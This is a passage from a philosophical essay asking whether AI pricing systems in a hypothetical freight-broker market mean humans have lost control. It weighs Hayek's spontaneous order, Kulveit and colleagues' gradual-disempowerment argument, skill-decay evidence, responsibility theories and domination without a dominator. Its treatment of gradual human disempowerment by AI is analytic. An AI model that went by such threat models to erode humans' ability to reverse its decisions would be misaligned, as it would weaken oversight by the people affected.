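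A law on contract lengths would be an example of the last, and would protect hauliers without changing any broker's software. So the theory offers a suitable remedy for the trade, although its definition doesn't cover what went wrong.

### Nobody ever ran the market

Some people would deny that anybody lost control, because a person chose each step. The directors signed for their systems, the customers accepted the overnight quotes, and no machine took anything by force.

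But people can choose to lose control. A man who freely puts his savings into a trust he can't revoke has still given up control of them. The argument also applies only to the people who chose. The small hauliers didn't choose any of the ten systems, and no director chose a trade without season-long contracts.

The economist Friedrich Hayek has a better argument. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he described what happens when tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without being told to. Most of them don't know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek later called patterns like this spontaneous orders, and he borrowed from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson the idea of results that come from human action but not from human design. Language and money are other examples. Hayek considered the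 market's lack of an author an advantage, because no planner could gather all the knowledge that prices bring together. On this view, people can't have lost control of the freight trade, since nobody ever controlled it, and they would be worse off if somebody did.

This is a good argument that a result without an author is not necessarily a loss of control. Season-long contracts had no author either. They were a custom that developed among brokers and hauliers, and no one complained then that freight was out of human control.

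Hayek's argument is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who don't claim that anyone used to run the economy. They compare the influence people have now with the influence people would have once AI did most of the work, and his argument doesn't show that this influence would stay the same. His case for markets relied on people acting on what they know about their own time and place, such as a clerk's knowledge of which roads flood in March. If pricing systems mostly respond to one another, prices may carry less of that knowledge. They could also carry more, since a system can follow the weather on every road at once. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one trade to another.

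Hayek also thought people should be able to change a market's rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted laws that limit working hours or ban poisonous substances, because they leave firms free to compete. He might have accepted a limit on how suddenly brokers can drop hauliers for the same reason, though he would have wanted to know its drawbacks. His defence of unplanned results therefore assumes a legislature that can still act, and doesn't cover cases where it no longer can.

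### Whether anyone could go back

The last argument that humans have not lost control is that they can take back what they have delegated. Each director could switch her system off now. But if she did so alone, her payoff would fall from −5 to −9, so this power is of little use to her unless others do the same.

The power can also decay while nobody uses it. Suppose each broker has eight clerks who know the hauliers well enough to manage season-long contracts, and needs at least three of them to do so. If a quarter of the remaining clerks leave each year and the broker doesn't replace them, it has six after one year, four or five after two, and three after three. During the fourth year it falls below three and can no longer go back to season-long contracts, although no director decided to give up that option.

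The broker could still train new clerks, so decay of this kind usually makes a return more expensive rather than impossible. If four of the ten brokers returned to season-long contracts, the ten firms together would still be 20 better off, before counting the cost of rebuilding staff. The brokers as a group would still gain if rebuilding cost each of the four less than 5. Above that, only someone who also cared about the hauliers would have a reason to pay for the change.

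There is a little evidence that skills do decay like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In a data-labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, people could overrule an AI system but were less likely to correct its mistakes when that took extra effort. Neither result shows that people lose skills for good, and the clinicians might recover theirs with practice. The report acknowledges that it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change.

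A government could pass a law without the brokers' clerks, so its power to reverse the change might last longer. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on that power. If a state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend more on the state, while the state would depend less on their taxes. The support would protect some of their economic influence but weaken their influence over the state.

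Jedlička objects that they may underestimate how people will react. He draws on the sociological idea that people respond to a situation as they understand it, so a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing. Alarm about AI could therefore provoke early resistance. But the same idea can also support the opposite prediction. If hauliers and ministers become convinced that nobody can change the trade, they won't use the power they still have to change it.

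### From "nobody is responsible" to "nobody is in control"

People can have control over an outcome even when it is hard to find anyone to blame for it. Control is only one of the conditions for blame, and an excuse based on ignorance doesn't show that control was missing. Any four brokers could have saved the small hauliers by keeping season-long contracts. They had that power even if none of them knew how many were needed, though in that case perhaps nobody is to blame.

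This example leaves some doubt, because a power that nobody knows about has little value. In a clearer example, a minister learns of the closures, holds public hearings, decides that faster freight for everybody justifies them, and pays the hauliers fair compensation. Many people would say that nobody is to blame for the remaining hardship. The government was still in control throughout, because it understood the result and could have prevented it.

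The reverse inference fails too. A man who starts a forest fire is to blame for it long after anybody can control it.

Van de Poel and Sand discuss two kinds of control distinguished by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control is the ability to act otherwise or bring about a different result. Guidance control requires only that an act come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons and that the result depend on the act in the right way. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for blame.

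It is hard to say what "the right way" is when several people contribute. In an example by Gunnar Björnsson, three people pour a substance into a lake, each unaware of the others, and any two of the three amounts would be enough to poison it. On Fischer and Ravizza's test, as on the but-for test, none of the three is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand disagree and think all three are equally responsible. They suggest a weaker test, which a person meets if their act would have made a difference in some possible situation. Each of the three meets it, because their act would have made a difference if only one of the other two had poured.

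All ten brokers pass this test, because each one's choice would have been decisive if exactly six others had delegated. But every voter in a national election passes it too, since the other votes might have been tied. Van de Poel and Sand admit that the test is quite weak, perhaps too weak. Even if it is correct, blame requires much less control than people want when they ask for human control of an economy. All ten directors could be to blame for the closures although none of them, alone or in any existing organisation, could steer the trade.

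Van de Poel and Sand's main argument is that someone can be responsible for seeing to a future outcome without being able to guarantee it. The director of a bus company is responsible for her passengers' safety even though she can't prevent a storm or a terrorist attack. She has to know a workable way of keeping them safe in normal circumstances, check that it is working, and step in if it isn't.

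Van de Poel and Sand add that a person can take on such a responsibility before she has the control it requires, if she can reasonably expect to gain that control. For example, a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood can't lower the speed limit or install traffic lights, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for road safety. But she can take responsibility for it by organising her neighbours or running for the city council. The owner of the three-lorry firm could do something similar for contract lengths. They think such a step usually deserves praise but isn't a duty. It can become a duty if the matter is serious or urgent, if the person is especially able to help, or if she has some connection with the problem. The brokers and the government have a stronger connection with the problem of contract lengths than the haulier does.

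So a lack of control at present doesn't rule out responsibility, and people who take responsibility may create control. Van de Poel and Sand don't think creating control is always wise. Engineers who tried to control the climate, for example, might create new risks that nobody could control. A freight board with enough power to fix every contract might also do more harm than the brokers did.

### Domination without a dominator

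The haulier might instead complain that the market dominates her. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Pettit also held that only an agent can dominate, which rules out a market. No broker could impose three-day contracts on the haulier at will, because she could have gone to a rival if one had offered longer contracts.

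Other writers believe domination can exist without a dominator. They often draw on Karl Marx, who argued in *Capital* (1867) that competition forces its laws on each capitalist from outside. He cited an 1863 petition in which 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. The firms said they deplored the long hours but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the following year.

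The directors could have sent much the same petition about season-long contracts. The word "domination" captures how market pressure restricts them as well as the hauliers, although the hauliers fare much worse. Nobody says that a drought dominates a farmer, though it also puts pressure on him. The market is different because people could change its rules. The complaint of domination is therefore most convincing when somebody could relieve the pressure and fails to, and it is then partly a complaint about them.

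A complaint of lost control, by contrast, becomes more convincing as the chance of relief disappears. In 1863 the potters and the children they employed had grounds to complain of the market's power over them, but Britain had not lost control of its potteries, since Parliament was able to regulate them a year later. So domination without a dominator is not the same as a loss of control.

### Did anyone choose it, and could anyone undo it?

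The cases are easier to compare if we ask whether anybody chose each result and whether anybody could still reverse it.

| Result | Did anybody choose it? | Could anybody still reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A law on contract lengths | Yes, the legislature | Yes, the legislature |
| The launch of a nuclear missile | Yes, whoever ordered it | No |
| The flash crash of 2010 | No | Yes, mostly, by pausing trade and cancelling some sales |
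| The ten brokers' trade today | No | Yes, four brokers together or the government |
| The same trade once the clerks and small hauliers have gone | No | Only at great expense |
| Climate change | No | People could stop further warming, but not undo much of the damage |
| The loss of most of English's case endings | No | No |

The flash crash took only minutes to reverse, but Nasdaq's cancellations didn't help someone who had sold at half price. Climate change lasts far longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that people can limit warming by bringing net carbon dioxide emissions to zero, but that some changes, such as rising seas, will be irreversible for centuries or longer. Nobody chose either result, so if climate change seems much more like a loss of control, the lack of an author can't be the reason.

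Outcomes that somebody chose also differ in whether people can undo them. A legislature can repeal its law next year, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. The person who ordered the launch is its author, but people have still lost control of the missile.

Giving the brokers' outcome an author wouldn't restore control to the people it affects. Suppose one company bought all ten brokers and decided to keep three-day contracts. The haulier would now know whom to blame, and the outcome would be under human control in the sense that one person could reverse it. But the haulier would have no more influence than before, and she could no longer hope that a rival would offer better terms.

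This is also a problem for using reversibility as the test. Somebody who could reverse a result may have no reason to consider anyone else, so the power has to belong to the people affected or to a body that answers to them. It also matters whether those who hold the power would use it if there were good reason to. A government exercises control if it studies the closures and decides not to act, but it has only formal power if it can't act because the brokers pay for its election campaigns. There are many cases in between, so control over a market is a matter of degree.

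Losing the power to reverse an outcome matters when people have a strong reason to reverse it, or may have one later. English lost most of its case endings over several centuries without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody could bring them back now, but few people mind because they have no reason to want them back. As AI spreads, people may not know in advance which decisions they will want to reverse, which is a reason to keep the power to do so even where delegation seems to be going well.

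The complaint is therefore explained more by the outcome being irreversible than by its lack of an author. The brokers' outcome was not a loss of human control just because nobody chose it. Hauliers and clerks had already lost some influence, a real but limited loss. The trade would be out of control in a more serious sense once no organisation accountable to them could change it at a cost that organisation could bear.

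Authorship still matters indirectly. Someone who chooses a result usually knows what it was meant to achieve and has a reason to check on it. When nobody has chosen a result, often nobody is monitoring it either, and people can lose the power to reverse it without noticing. People can monitor a result nobody chose, as stock exchanges do when they track an index, but in the freight trade nobody counts the clerks who still know how to run a season-long contract.
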